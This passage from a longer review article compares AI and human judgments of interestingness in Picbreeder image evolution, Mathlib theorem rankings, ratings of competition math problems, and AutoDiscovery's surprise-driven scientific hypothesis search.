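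Agents that remembered the whole session recovered most of the lost variety. They also had an instruction to explain what was new about each image and to avoid anything redundant or boring, so the improvement may come from the instruction rather than the memory. Even with this instruction, their images were no more varied than those of the default agents.

Giving the agents personalities helped most. A language model wrote up to 1,000 character traits, and each session began with one of them. One agent acted like a plumber searching for leaks, and another preferred images that evoke the smell of campfire smoke. With only ten traits, each agent kept to its own part of the archive. An agent looking for the dry red of terracotta clay published one plain red image after another. With 1,000 traits, an agent rarely found its own earlier work among the 100 images on view, so it usually had to build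 on an image that suited a different taste.

This version slightly exceeded the human archive on semantic coverage, with 0.734 against 0.730. But 10 to 20% of its images were dense, mostly gray patterns in which a person can't recognize anything, and these scored especially high on semantic coverage. Earle and colleagues compare them to adversarial images, which a neural network confidently labels as some object although people see only noise. An agent looking for jealousy or a wailing siren may find it in almost any busy texture, and the captioning model may then describe each texture differently. One of the traits a language model proposed was the look of bad television reception, so the search rewarded the kind of static that had misled earlier curiosity formulas.

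### Two ancestries of a car

People and agents both bred images of cars, but the cars' ancestors show that they chose differently. One car in the human archive descends from a face, which became an eye, then a frog, and then the car. In a similar story from Stanley, retold in lecture slides from UT Austin, a user was breeding variations of an alien's face when the eyes moved down and the picture began to look like a car. The user dropped the alien and started breeding cars.

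The agents' car has nine published stages, which the model titled "Chrome Bird", "Driver's Seat", "Dashboard View", "Vintage Chrome", "Chrome Insignia", "Vintage Hood Ornament", "Chrome Roadster", "Chrome Speedster" and "Chrome Streamliner". The first step is a large change of subject, from a bird to a car seat. After that, the agents stayed with cars and shiny metal.

The researchers picked this pair because the two cars look alike, so it can only illustrate the difference. The low tree balance of the default agents is broader evidence that they kept going back to the same images. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* concludes that people are better at noticing a lucky accident, refining it, and then making a larger leap. Agents also notice interesting patterns but tend to get stuck in them. Sakana AI admits it doesn't fully understand what the agents lack.

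The way people bred the skull also affected the network that draws it. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* compared this network with one trained directly to draw the same skull. Changing a single weight in the bred network could open the mouth or make an eye wink, while such changes wrecked the picture in the trained network. Earle and colleagues repeated the test on a skull from one of their agents' archives. The image mostly stayed a skull and changed smoothly, but no weight controlled a feature as clear as the mouth. This result comes from a single, cruder skull, but it suggests that letting models choose the images can bring some of the same benefits.

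### Why the agents may have chosen differently

The experiment differs from the original site in several ways that have nothing to do with taste, and these differences could explain the results. The simplest explanation, though, is that a model trained on vast amounts of human data still doesn't choose as people do. That would weaken OMNI's assumption that such a model has absorbed the human sense of what is interesting.

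The prompt probably matters most. Picbreeder encouraged its users to follow whatever they found interesting, while the agents were told to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects. A soda can lid fully meets that goal, but a strange shape that might turn into something better does not. The scores fit this explanation, since the default agents came closest to people on the measure that rewards recognizable objects. Woolley and Stanley report that people who set out to breed a particular kind of picture, such as a butterfly, usually failed, though "familiar objects" is a much looser goal.

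The main comparisons varied noise, memory and personalities but kept this goal, so we don't know what the agents would have done if told to follow their interest. But the prompt can't fully explain the results, because there are thousands of familiar objects, and an agent told to depict them has no reason to publish the same can dozens of times.

People could also stop a session whenever they liked. Half of the published images took 11 generations or fewer, and one took 765. If a session went badly, people could go back a few steps or give up, and the failure never entered the archive. The agents had to publish something after exactly 20 generations. Earle and colleagues think this restriction probably matters a lot. They imposed it because agents that could choose when to publish did so almost immediately, and then published slight variations of the same image.

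The agents also came from one model, which tends to give much the same answer each time, while Picbreeder had hundreds of registered users. Giving the agents personalities helped, which suggests that this lack of variety accounts for part of the gap. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushrooms.

### Can the models see well enough?

Agents could also choose badly because they misperceive the images. Earle and colleagues note that agents sometimes mixed up the positions of images or misdescribed them. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, Abdullahu and Grabner (2025) found a similar weakness in a much simpler task. They showed GPT-4o 2,500 pairs of everyday photos and asked which was more interesting, then swapped the order and asked again. In 36% of the pairs, GPT-4o chose whichever photo was shown second both times.

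They dropped those pairs and compared GPT-4o's remaining answers with the majority vote of five online workers. The two agreed 66.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement rose to 73.8% on pairs where at least four of the five workers chose the same photo. GPT-4o therefore predicts which photos people find interesting better than chance, but it is far from a reliable substitute for them. The workers earned one cent per answer, so carelessness may explain some of the disagreement.

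Abdullahu and Grabner also asked workers and GPT-4o whether individual photos were interesting. For 99.9% of the photos, most workers said yes, and GPT-4o said yes for 95.3%. Such a yes-or-no question is nearly useless as a filter, at least for photos. Making the judge choose between two candidates gives more information.

Telling GPT-4o to answer as a man or a woman, as a younger or older person, or as someone from North America or Africa made no difference to its choices in the 116 pairs that could be compared. The personalities in the Picbreeder experiment may have worked better because they named something to look for, such as a color or a shape.

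A search needs a judge that can pick out the best candidates, which may be harder than ranking them all correctly. Krol and McCormack (2026), in *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model*, worked with an artist whose software makes abstract line drawings. The artist ranked 100 drawings by comparing 1,500 pairs. A small vision-language model compared all the pairs too, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with the artist's, where 1 would mean the same order. But their top fives had no drawings in common. The reported overlap works out to one drawing in the top ten and nine in the top 20.

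Many of the 100 drawings were messy and shapeless, so a model could get a high correlation just by ranking those last. When the artist used the model to breed new drawings, it found some promising ones, including a few that looked like butterflies. After several generations, though, it often drifted toward designs that were too dark and dense, even with a prompt to avoid them. The Picbreeder agents may have had the same difficulty. They could tell an object from noise but may not have recognized which odd shape was worth keeping.

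### Scores and searches based on embeddings

All the scores in the Picbreeder comparison except tree balance come from models trained on human images and text. Earle and colleagues say the human archive looks more evocative and varied, and they designed the scores to capture that impression. They didn't have independent viewers compare the archives, so the scores may miss whatever else people liked about the images. The scores can also understate the gap between the archives, as with the gray patterns, and the personalities may have narrowed the gap in scores more than the difference people would see.

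Embeddings can also guide a search directly, without asking a model for its opinion. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, use them to find simulated worlds in which simple rules produce lifelike patterns. CLIP, a model that learned to match images with their captions, embeds pictures of each simulation. The program can then look for a world that matches a phrase such as "a caterpillar", for a collection of worlds that all look different, or for a world that keeps producing new sights. To find worlds of the last kind, it compares the picture at each moment with the most similar earlier picture and prefers worlds where this similarity is low on average. The Game of Life, famous for its endless variety of patterns, scored in the top 5% of the 262,144 rule sets in its family on this measure. Kumar and colleagues also searched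 for varied worlds with DINOv2, a model trained on images without any text. They judged the results almost as good as CLIP's, and both much better than those from comparing pixels directly. Much of a search's ability to measure visual variety may therefore not depend on human writing, though people still took and collected most of the pictures such models learn from.

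## Theorems: a model's judgments compared with what mathematicians single out

Picbreeder's records show which images people published, but models produced most of the scores that compared those images with the agents' images. Mathematics allows a more direct test, because mathematicians mark some theorems as more important than others, and a program can check a judge's ratings against those marks, one theorem at a time. Gangloff (2026) did this in *What makes a theorem interesting?* for language models and for a much simpler judge, a weighted sum of measurements such as proof length.

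Most of the data come from Mathlib, a shared library of about 237,000 hand-written theorems for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Mathematicians single out theorems there in three ways:

- **Main results.** Contributors start each file with a description that often lists its main results. These lists contain 3,205 theorems.
- **Curated lists.** Four lists link to theorems in the library: 100 famous theorems used to compare proof checkers, a longer list drawn from Wikipedia, an overview of the library, and an undergraduate curriculum.
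- **Names.** For 1,684 theorems, a comment in the file calls the theorem by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem".

The three sets hardly overlap, so a ranking that agrees with all of them has probably picked up more than one group's habits.

### Turning a theorem into a score

Gangloff computed 15 features that are available as soon as a theorem has a proof. They include the length of the statement, the number of hypotheses, the length of the proof relative to the statement, and the number of layers of earlier results under the proof. A few, such as how predictable the statement's wording is, rely on language models. Proofs run longer in some areas of mathematics than in others, so the program compares each theorem only with others in its area.

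The score is a weighted sum, w₁φ₁ + … + wₖφₖ, where the φs are the features and the ws are their weights. Logistic regression, a standard method, finds the weights that best separate the theorems a group singled out from the rest. The program then tests those weights on files it didn't use for fitting. The table shows the calculation for two invented theorems, with real weights from a smaller version that has five features. The feature values are in standard deviations above or below the average.

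| Feature | Weight | Theorem A | Theorem B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the statement | 0.09 | −1 | 1 |
| Number of hypotheses | 0.30 | 0 | 2 |
| Length of the proof relative to the statement | 0.34 | 2 | −1 |
| Layers of earlier results under the proof | 0.46 | 1 | −1 |
| Spread of areas the proof draws on | 0.16 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **1.21** | **−0.11** |

Theorem A has a short statement and a long proof that builds on a lot of earlier work, so it ranks above theorem B.

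Gangloff grades a ranking by its AUROC, the chance that a theorem the group singled out ranks above one it didn't. For example, two singled-out theorems and three others form six pairs. If the ranking puts the singled-out theorem higher in five of them, its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The judge was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. The prompt asked it to predict how significant or central working mathematicians would consider a result, rather than give its own opinion. The scale ran from 0 for a routine lemma to 9 for a famous landmark. The program hid the theorems' names because they could have given away the famous ones.

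### The judge against the weighted sum

| Ranking by | Main results | Lists | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the proof relative to the statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Layers of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Use in later proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

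The features did better than the judge on all three sets, and the two together did better than either alone. No single feature did as well as the sum of all of them. Adding information about later use to the features made almost no difference, so a program could score a theorem as soon as the theorem is proved.

But this comparison puts the judge at a disadvantage, because many of the features describe the proof and the judge was given only the statement. Gangloff therefore also gave the judge the proofs of about 24,000 theorems. The features score lower here than in the first table because this is a different selection of theorems.

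| Ranking by | Main results | Lists | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 features | 0.748 | 0.775 | 0.812 |
| Judge shown the statement and proof | 0.761 | 0.820 | 0.794 |
| Features and judge together | 0.790 | 0.834 | 0.835 |

The judge was now clearly better on the lists, and the other two differences were within the margin of error. The judge was still at a disadvantage, because the features' weights were fitted to the mathematicians' own choices and the judge was given none of them. A larger open model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, gave similar ratings. Today's best models have far more mathematical knowledge than either, so they might well beat the features.

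An AUROC of 0.78 is also of limited use to a program that has to pick a few winners. Only about one Mathlib theorem in 74 is marked as a main result, so in a typical batch of 1,000 theorems, about 210 unmarked ones would rank above the average marked one. A program could use these rankings to discard much of the dull material, but someone would still have to choose from what remains.

### What the judge knows that the features don't

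Gangloff attributes the judge's lead on the lists to its knowledge of the canon, the results that mathematicians teach, survey and treat as landmarks. The lead was about the same on every list, and on named theorems the judge did slightly worse than the features. Under the simpler explanation that the model recognizes famous statements, its lead should have been largest on the lists of landmark theorems, absent on the undergraduate curriculum, and present on named theorems.

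This argument works by elimination, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart. A model learns what undergraduates study from textbooks and course pages, and it would learn which theorems are famous from the same sources. On either explanation, the judge has extra information about mathematicians and their habits that no measurement of the theorem itself could supply.

### How much the groups agree

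Gangloff next asked whether the three groups value the same things. One way to find out is to fit a single set of shared weights to all three, use it to rank the theorems for each group, and see how much accuracy is lost compared with the group's own weights:

share = (AUROC with shared weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with own weights − 0.5)

The formula subtracts 0.5 because guessing scores 0.5. For main results, the shared weights score 0.758 and the group's own weights score 0.783, so the share is 0.258 / 0.283, or about 91%. The share is 99% for the lists and 98% for names.

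These percentages are somewhat too high, because the shared weights were fitted partly to each group's own choices. A stricter test, using weights fitted only to another group, shows that the groups agree on a lot but not everything. Weights fitted to named theorems reach 0.706 on main results, which is 73% by the same formula. The other five pairings give between 83% and 95%.

The shared weights give a high score to a theorem whose proof is long relative to its statement, rests on a deep chain of earlier results and draws on several areas. Differing from earlier theorems and spelling out the hypotheses also raise the score.

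Gangloff gave each area of Mathlib its own weights, and they predicted that area's choices slightly worse than weights fitted to all areas together. One reason is that each area has fewer examples, which makes its weights less reliable. Separate weights would have predicted better only if tastes differed enough between areas, such as algebra and probability, to outweigh this. The features may also miss the qualities on which areas differ, such as whether a theorem classifies something or gives a sharp estimate.

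Authors differ slightly but consistently in which theorems they choose to state in their introductions. Gangloff studied these choices for 500 mathematicians who had posted many papers online. The program split each author's papers in half and measured how far the weights for each half departed from the average. The departures for the two halves correlated at 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for two random sets of papers from the same field. Taking an author's taste into account improved the AUROC by only 0.008.

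### Agreement within one culture

Even perfect agreement among the groups wouldn't prove that some theorems are objectively more interesting. The people who write Mathlib, curate its lists and name its theorems learned from much the same textbooks, so they may agree because of their education rather than something in the theorems. Data from within the group can't separate the two explanations. Gangloff's approach is to test the same weights on increasingly distant communities, on the theory that a merely cultural preference should eventually disappear.

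Two other libraries, Metamath's set.mm and HOL Light, use different logics from Mathlib and have different contributors. Five of the features exist in all three libraries, and none of the five needs a language model. On the list of 100 famous theorems, weights fitted on Mathlib scored 0.769 in set.mm, almost as good as the 0.778 of weights fitted on set.mm itself. In HOL Light, the Mathlib weights scored 0.686, and weights fitted on HOL Light scored 0.739. On theorems named after a person, the Mathlib weights did better in both libraries than the weights fitted there.

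This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the list of 100 theorems is the same in every library and is also one of the lists behind Mathlib's weights. Sylow's theorems are likewise named after Sylow in every library. The test shows that famous theorems have similar proofs in different logics, but not that separate communities independently chose the same kind of theorem. The weights did worse where set.mm's contributors had made more choices of their own. They scored only 0.547 on theorems that a comment traces to a textbook, and 0.416, worse than guessing, on theorems with other names, which in set.mm are mostly elementary laws such as the commutative law.

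In 20,144 ordinary research papers from 2010 to 2018, Gangloff compared the theorems stated in the introduction with the other results in the same paper. The judge did clearly best, scoring 0.669, compared with 0.626 for features of the proof and 0.529 for features of the statement. Informal proofs leave most of their dependencies unstated, so a program can't count the layers of dependencies as it can in Mathlib.

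Gangloff acknowledges that all these communities consist of people doing mathematics today. Agreement across more communities makes a shared standard look less like a local habit, but no available data could show that a mind with a different history would share it.

### Predicting later choices

A judge may rate a theorem highly because its training data describes how the theorem became important. Gangloff tried to rule this out by predicting choices that people made later. One test was to predict which theorems curators would add next to Mathlib's lists, starting from the lists as they stood at four dates. The features scored 0.80 to 0.85 and the judge 0.85 to 0.89. But most additions were classical results that were famous long before anyone put them into Mathlib, and the judge's training data may have included the lists.

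Citations are a better and harder test of foresight. Gangloff looked for sentences in later papers that cite a particular result, such as "Theorem 3.2" of an earlier paper. The features predicted which results others would cite with an AUROC of 0.569, the judge with 0.591, and both together with 0.601. Checking only whether the authors had stated a result in the introduction, and whether they had called it a theorem or a lemma, gave 0.625. These signs of what the authors thought mattered predicted citations better than either method, though adding the features and the judge helped a little.

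Gangloff also scored 1,418 papers that appeared after the release of all the models involved. The judge's AUROC rose from 0.674 to 0.702 on these papers, whereas it should have fallen if the judge had relied on memory. The recent papers came with more complete source files, which might hide a small loss, but there is no sign that the judge depended on having already read the papers.

### Near-copies of a theorem

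An automatic mathematician would produce many slightly different versions of each result and have to decide which to keep. To imitate this, Gangloff had a language model write dull variants, such as special cases and weaker versions, of 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out. A prover confirmed that the variants were true. The judge ranked the original first in 34% of groups, compared with 21% for guessing.

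The features seemed to do far better, at 55%. Nearly all of this came from measuring how predictable each statement was after the text that preceded the original in its file. The contributors had written that text to lead up to the original, so it revealed which statement was the original. Without this measure, the features reached 33%. Even that had little to do with quality, because the weights reflected how the language model wrote each kind of variant. Weights trained without any special cases ranked the special case above the original 84% of the time.

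Choices are also an imperfect stand-in for interest. A theorem may be on a curriculum because it is easy to teach, or have a name because its author was well known, while a beautiful lemma in a little-read paper goes unnoticed. Gangloff accepts this because the alternative is to ask people, which gives smaller samples and answers shaped by the question. The three groups have different biases, so a single bias is less likely to explain a pattern found in all of them. But a single researcher chose the features, and a quality that no feature measures can't appear in the results.

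### Compression as a reason for interest

Depth, and short statements with long proofs, may matter to so many groups because mathematics expresses a lot in a few symbols. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) compare it to the way we write numbers. The numeral 1,000 replaces a thousand strokes, and a handful of such symbols is enough to write enormous numbers. Each definition or theorem is likewise a short name for something longer, and can be used to build others.

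Aksenov and colleagues measured how much names shorten the mathematics in Mathlib by replacing every name with what it stands for until only basic symbols remained. An entry typically takes 50 to 120 words and symbols to write, however many layers of names it builds on. Its fully expanded length roughly doubles with each layer, so ten layers multiply it by about a thousand. The longest entry expands to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. They also proved that in a simplified model where symbols can come in any order and every order means something different, a modest number of names can't shorten expressions much. From this they infer that human mathematics is a small and unusually compressible part of everything that can be proved. They suggest that programs could look for interesting theorems in that part, for example by favoring short statements that need enormous proofs.

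A related proposal, in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (Bengio and Malkin, 2024), is to value a new theorem by how well it helps a small collection of theorems summarize all provable statements. A good collection is short, and many other statements follow from it in a few steps. An ugly variant of a known theorem would have no value, because it lengthens the collection without letting other results be proved in fewer steps. Nobody can calculate this value exactly, so a program would need approximations, such as how often other proofs use the theorem. Bengio and Malkin want a goal that requires no human labels of what is interesting, although they think pretraining the system on theorems that people like would be efficient.

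Compression is attractive because it gives a reason for interest that doesn't depend on human taste. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) points out that even a program a billion times faster than people couldn't work through a proof with 10¹⁰⁰ steps, and therefore recommends that exploring programs look for compressible areas, as people do.

Gangloff's data support this only in part. The number of layers under a theorem is closely related to its expanded length, and it was the best single feature in the first comparison, though it predicted much less well than the full sum. Another feature measured how much space the library saves by stating a theorem once. If n proofs use the theorem, the saving is (n − 1) × (length of its proof) − (length of its statement). A theorem with a 10-symbol statement and a 100-symbol proof that five other proofs use would save 4 ×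 100 − 10 = 390 symbols. This is one of the features that measure later use, which as a group predicted the mathematicians' choices poorly. Technical lemmas can save a lot of space without anyone admiring them, and some admired theorems, such as Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, have short proofs.

Definitions fit the idea better. Later use best predicted which definitions Mathlib's contributors listed as important, with an AUROC of 0.677. The features available at the start reached 0.609 and the judge only 0.549. It seems people value a definition for what it makes possible, which nobody can tell from the definition alone.

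### Programs that score interest

A program can also search for its own formula for interest. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025), a system starts with a few concepts, such as zero, "the next number" and equality, and builds new ones by fixed rules. For example, applying the rule "there exists" to multiplication produces divisibility, since x divides y if there is some z with x × z = y. There are soon far too many combinations to explore, so a short computer program scores each concept and the system builds on those with high scores.

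A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes these scoring programs. Each one guides the system for a minute at a time and is graded by how many known concepts and theorems the system rediscovers. The model then writes new programs based on the best ones. One version, EvoAbstract, also collects useful pieces of code for reuse. The target list for number theory had 180 items from an introductory textbook, and the list for a number system with 27 elements had 67. The table shows the average number rediscovered.

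| Source of the scores | From zero and "next" | From basic arithmetic | 27-element system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choices) | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Best formula written by people | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 programs | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o, best of 64 programs | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Evolved programs | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Evolved programs with reused code | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

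The best formula written by people preferred concepts that take few steps to build. GPT-4o's programs did worse on average and often gave high scores to early concepts that proved unproductive. Zhang and colleagues argued that people find it hard to put their sense of what is interesting into a formula, and this result suggests that a language model does too. GPT-4o never rated a concept directly, so the result doesn't show that it would be a poor judge.

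The improvement came from repeated grading against a textbook, so the only discoveries that counted were ones people had already thought worth teaching. Human choices therefore shaped the formula, as they had shaped Gangloff's weights, although Gangloff describes this system as learning what is interesting from its own exploration, independently of what people select. The best programs found only about 24 of the 180 items, including powers and prime numbers but few of the theorems. One fault was that they gave equality too high a score, which filled the theory with redundant statements.

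### Asking people directly

Gangloff inferred what mathematicians value from the traces they left. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) instead asked 63 online participants to rate competition problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty, and gave the same problems to 12 language models.

The models' average ratings explained between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. The average ratings from one random half of the people explained 72% of the variation in the other half's, so the best models predicted people's average ratings about as well as other people did. But there were only 18 problems, and part of the agreement may come from easy distinctions, such as telling 28 + 13 apart from harder problems.

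Models and people agreed on average ratings, but people disagreed with one another much more than a model's repeated answers did. Mishra and colleagues measured how many points the ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one set into another. The distance between two halves of the human group was 9.5 points. The distance between a single model's ratings and the human ratings ranged from 12.4 for the small Mistral 7B to 21.9 for OpenAI's o3, a much stronger mathematician. Pooling the answers of o3 and three Mistral models reduced the distance to 9.1. Giving the Picbreeder agents a thousand personalities had similarly made their images more varied.

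The models also tied interest to difficulty more closely than people did. Difficulty ratings explained 47% of the variation in a typical person's interest ratings, but over 80% for most models. Among the most common reasons that 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad gave for finding a problem interesting were a simple, elegant statement and a solution that needs no advanced techniques. A judge that mostly rewards difficulty would undervalue such problems.

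The most important result for an automatic search is that the judges could hardly tell which model-written problems people would find interesting. Mishra and colleagues had three models write 90 problems, removed the faulty ones, and asked 30 new participants to rate the rest. People found many of them interesting, with average ratings of about 60 out of 100 for all three models. But even the best judge's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with the human ratings, too weak to rule out chance, and models that agreed with people about human-written problems were no better at judging these. The model-written problems may have been too similar in quality to rank. They also differed in content from the human-written ones, so they may have been unfamiliar to the judges, as they would be in any search that fills its archive with problems it generated.

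## Scientific findings: surprise measured by a model's own beliefs

In *AUTODISCOVERY* (2025), Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues avoid the problem of unreliable judges by not asking models what is interesting. They argue that scientists disagree too much about this for an automatic substitute to be reliable, and they name OMNI among the systems that use one. Their own system, AutoDiscovery, looks for patterns in scientific data. It asks a language model whether a claim is true, tests the claim on the data, and asks again. The claim scores if the model's answers change enough.

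### How a change of belief becomes a score

The user supplies a dataset and a description of it, but no research question. Several copies of a language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, then share the work. One proposes an analysis and another a hypothesis about how it will turn out, for example that fish evolve at more similar rates in neighboring South American river basins than in distant ones. Others write the code, interpret the output, and check that the analysis followed the plan. The program scores each hypothesis as follows:

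1. **Ask before.** Show GPT-4o only the hypothesis and ask 30 times whether it is true. Some randomness in the model's word choice lets the answers differ. Call the number of "true" answers k.
2. **Test.** Run the analysis on the data.
3. **Ask after.** Show GPT-4o the results as well and ask another 30 times. Call the number of "true" answers m.
4. **Compare.** The belief before the test is (1 + k) / 32, and the belief after it is (1 + k + m) / 62. If the two lie on different sides of 0.5, the finding is a surprise.

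The program starts with one imaginary "true" answer and one imaginary "false" answer, so a belief without any evidence is 0.5. The table shows four invented cases.

| "True" before | "True" after | Belief before | Belief after | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 25/32 = 0.78 | 28/62 = 0.45 | yes |
| 24 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 25/32 = 0.78 | 34/62 = 0.55 | no |
| 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 31/32 = 0.97 | 32/62 = 0.52 | no |
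| 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 31/32 = 0.97 | 31/62 = 0.50 | yes |

In the second case, the model says "false" 21 times out of 30 after seeing the results, but the finding doesn't count because the formula includes the first 30 answers in the later belief. A unanimous expectation counts as overturned only if every later answer goes the other way. (The rule accepts a belief of exactly 0.5.)

Agarwal and colleagues combined the model's answers from before and after it saw evidence, because the later answers alone can fail to reflect its earlier belief. GPT-4o's initial belief that health is a strong predictor of lifespan was 0.96. After they showed it 25 facts in favor and 25 against, its new answers averaged 0.51, as if it had never had an opinion. Combining both sets of answers gave 0.74, which is closer to how a person with a well-founded belief would react to mixed evidence.

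The two fractions are averages of Beta distributions, which are curves that show how plausible each degree of belief from 0 to 1 is. The paper also measures how far apart the two curves are with a standard formula, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and calls the result Bayesian surprise. It is about 7.6 in the first case above, but the original search used only the yes or no in the last column.

An update from February 2026 changed two parts of this procedure. The model can now choose among five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because a model that leans only slightly toward "true" may still say "true" nearly every time, which makes its belief look too strong. The search also rewards the size of the change in the average belief, because many informative findings had moved that average to just short of 0.5.

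### How the search picks the next hypothesis

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree. Each new one grows out of an earlier one, and the model that writes it sees all the experiments on the path back to the root. To decide where to continue, the program gives each branch this score:

(surprises in the branch / tests in the branch) + C · √(2 · ln(tests in the parent's branch) / tests in the branch)

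The first part favors branches that have often produced surprises, and the second favors branches with few tests so far. The constant C sets the balance between them. Suppose C is 1 and the parent's branch has had 20 tests. A branch with 6 surprises in 15 tests scores 0.40 + 0.63 = 1.03, while a branch with 1 surprise in 4 tests scores 0.25 + 1.22 = 1.47. The program continues with the second branch, even though it has produced surprises less often, because four tests are too few to rule it out.

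Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioral science, with 500 hypotheses for each. They compared it with four simpler searches that used the same surprise rule. One generated each hypothesis independently, one followed a single long chain, one always continued from the best branch, and one kept only the eight best hypotheses at each level. AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29% more surprises than the simpler searches and came first on 17 of the 21 datasets. When they replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, AutoDiscovery did no better than the search that always continued from the best branch.

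### What surprised people

These counts show only that the search is good at surprising a language model. To test whether the findings also surprise people, Agarwal and colleagues recruited online raters with a master's degree or doctorate in science, mathematics or engineering. Three raters rated each of more than 500 hypotheses. Some came from versions of the search that rewarded a model's direct opinion instead of a change in its belief. Ratings in the table run from 0 to 1.

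| What the search rewarded | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the model's belief | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says it is surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says it is interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says it is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The first column is strong evidence for the method. GPT-4o predicted poorly what surprises people when asked directly, but predicted it well when the program compared its answers before and after the test. The paper calls the raters domain experts, though some said they knew little about the subject. How well the raters knew the subject hardly affected the result.

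The interest ratings, by contrast, are almost the same in every row. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the meaning of "interesting" is too unclear to guide a search. But the survey may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference. Raters saw one hypothesis at a time, and Abdullahu and Grabner found that people call nearly every photo interesting when they don't have to choose between two. Raters also judged the hypothesis rather than its outcome, and a dull claim can become interesting when it turns out to be false. Still, the study provides no evidence that a search for surprise finds hypotheses that people consider more interesting.

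### Being surprised twice

Earlier curiosity programs avoided getting stuck on television static by rewarding learning instead of surprise. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents lack this kind of curiosity because the model's weights stay fixed while the agents explore. An agent's prompt may include its earlier discoveries, but the model that makes the predictions doesn't learn from them.

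A related problem is that the original AutoDiscovery asks the model for its initial belief about each hypothesis without telling it what the search has already found, so a claim that follows from an earlier discovery can count as another surprise. A follow-up, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026), showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking. The average number of surprises in a run of 200 hypotheses fell from 85 to 53. Human experts also thought that earlier findings would have helped them anticipate 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

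Rewarding only surprises that survived this check was not enough to improve the search, which kept returning to the same areas until the researchers added three rules. The program now skips hypotheses that earlier findings already make much more or less believable, discards rewordings, and prefers the candidate whose embedding is least similar to those of its 25 nearest predecessors. Together, these changes raised the number of lasting surprises by 31%. The last rule uses nearly the same formula as novelty search, so the method again includes a hand-chosen measure of difference alongside the model's beliefs.

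### Surprise is not importance

Human purposes influence other parts of the system, even though the surprise rule doesn't mention them. The system prompts a language model to propose a "creative and interesting new experiment", so the model's sense of what is interesting still shapes the candidate analyses. People also decided what to record in each dataset, and the researchers chose datasets partly for their links to leading publications.

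The model's initial beliefs come from human text too. In *Revealing What Was Missed* (2026), Paulson, Stanton and Reitz describe early results from cancer data, in which AutoDiscovery reproduced well-known facts, such as the higher frequency of a certain mutation in younger melanoma patients, and classed them as unsurprising. A model that had not been trained on text about cancer would have had no basis for filtering them out. Filtering them out requires knowledge of what researchers have found rather than a preference for certain findings, although researchers have written most about the questions they cared about.

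Surprises can also be worthless, because a true claim can fail in a dataset that is too small to show it. More of the surprises came from plausible claims that the data failed to support than from implausible claims that held up.

*Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer* (Majumder, Linak and colleagues, August 2026) is the clearest test of whether surprising findings matter. It ran AutoDiscovery on public data from 1,097 breast cancer patients. In the first run, AutoDiscovery had only a description of how the data was organized. It tested 100 hypotheses at about 19 cents each, and 27 became more believable after the analysis. Doctors considered none of them clinically useful.

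An oncologist then spent about four hours writing short comments on the weaknesses or clinical value of these hypotheses. With these comments in its prompt, the system tested 500 more hypotheses. The researchers looked at the 13 whose believability had risen most. The first two were notable but gave doctors nothing to act on. The third was that two genes that help restrain immune attacks are more active in lobular tumors than in the more common ductal ones. Doctors had thought that lobular tumors provoke little immune response, and several immunotherapy trials had excluded patients with them.

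The finding also appeared in a second group of patients, though the difference was small. For one of the genes, the median activity was 5.54 in lobular and 5.48 in ductal tumors (p = 0.034). Under the microscope, 12 lobular tumors contained more of the relevant immune cells than normal breast tissue did, but this part of the study did not include ductal tumors. Majumder and colleagues also cite earlier targeted studies that suggested the same thing.

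The second run was five times as large as the first, so the oncologist's comments may not explain the whole improvement. But a person supplied the standard of clinical usefulness and chose the third finding over two that ranked higher. Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops AutoDiscovery, likewise describes it as a tool that scientists guide, and leaves them to decide which findings deserve further work.

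### A score that needs no beliefs

A program can also score patterns without a language model. Totis, Pozanco and Borrajo (2025), in *Unveiling Interesting Insights*, take over a list of four things that make a pattern interesting:

- **Relevance:** it bears on what the user wants to know.
- **Surprise:** it departs from what the user expects.
- **Novelty:** the user doesn't know it yet.
- **Peculiarity:** it stands out from comparable items in the data.

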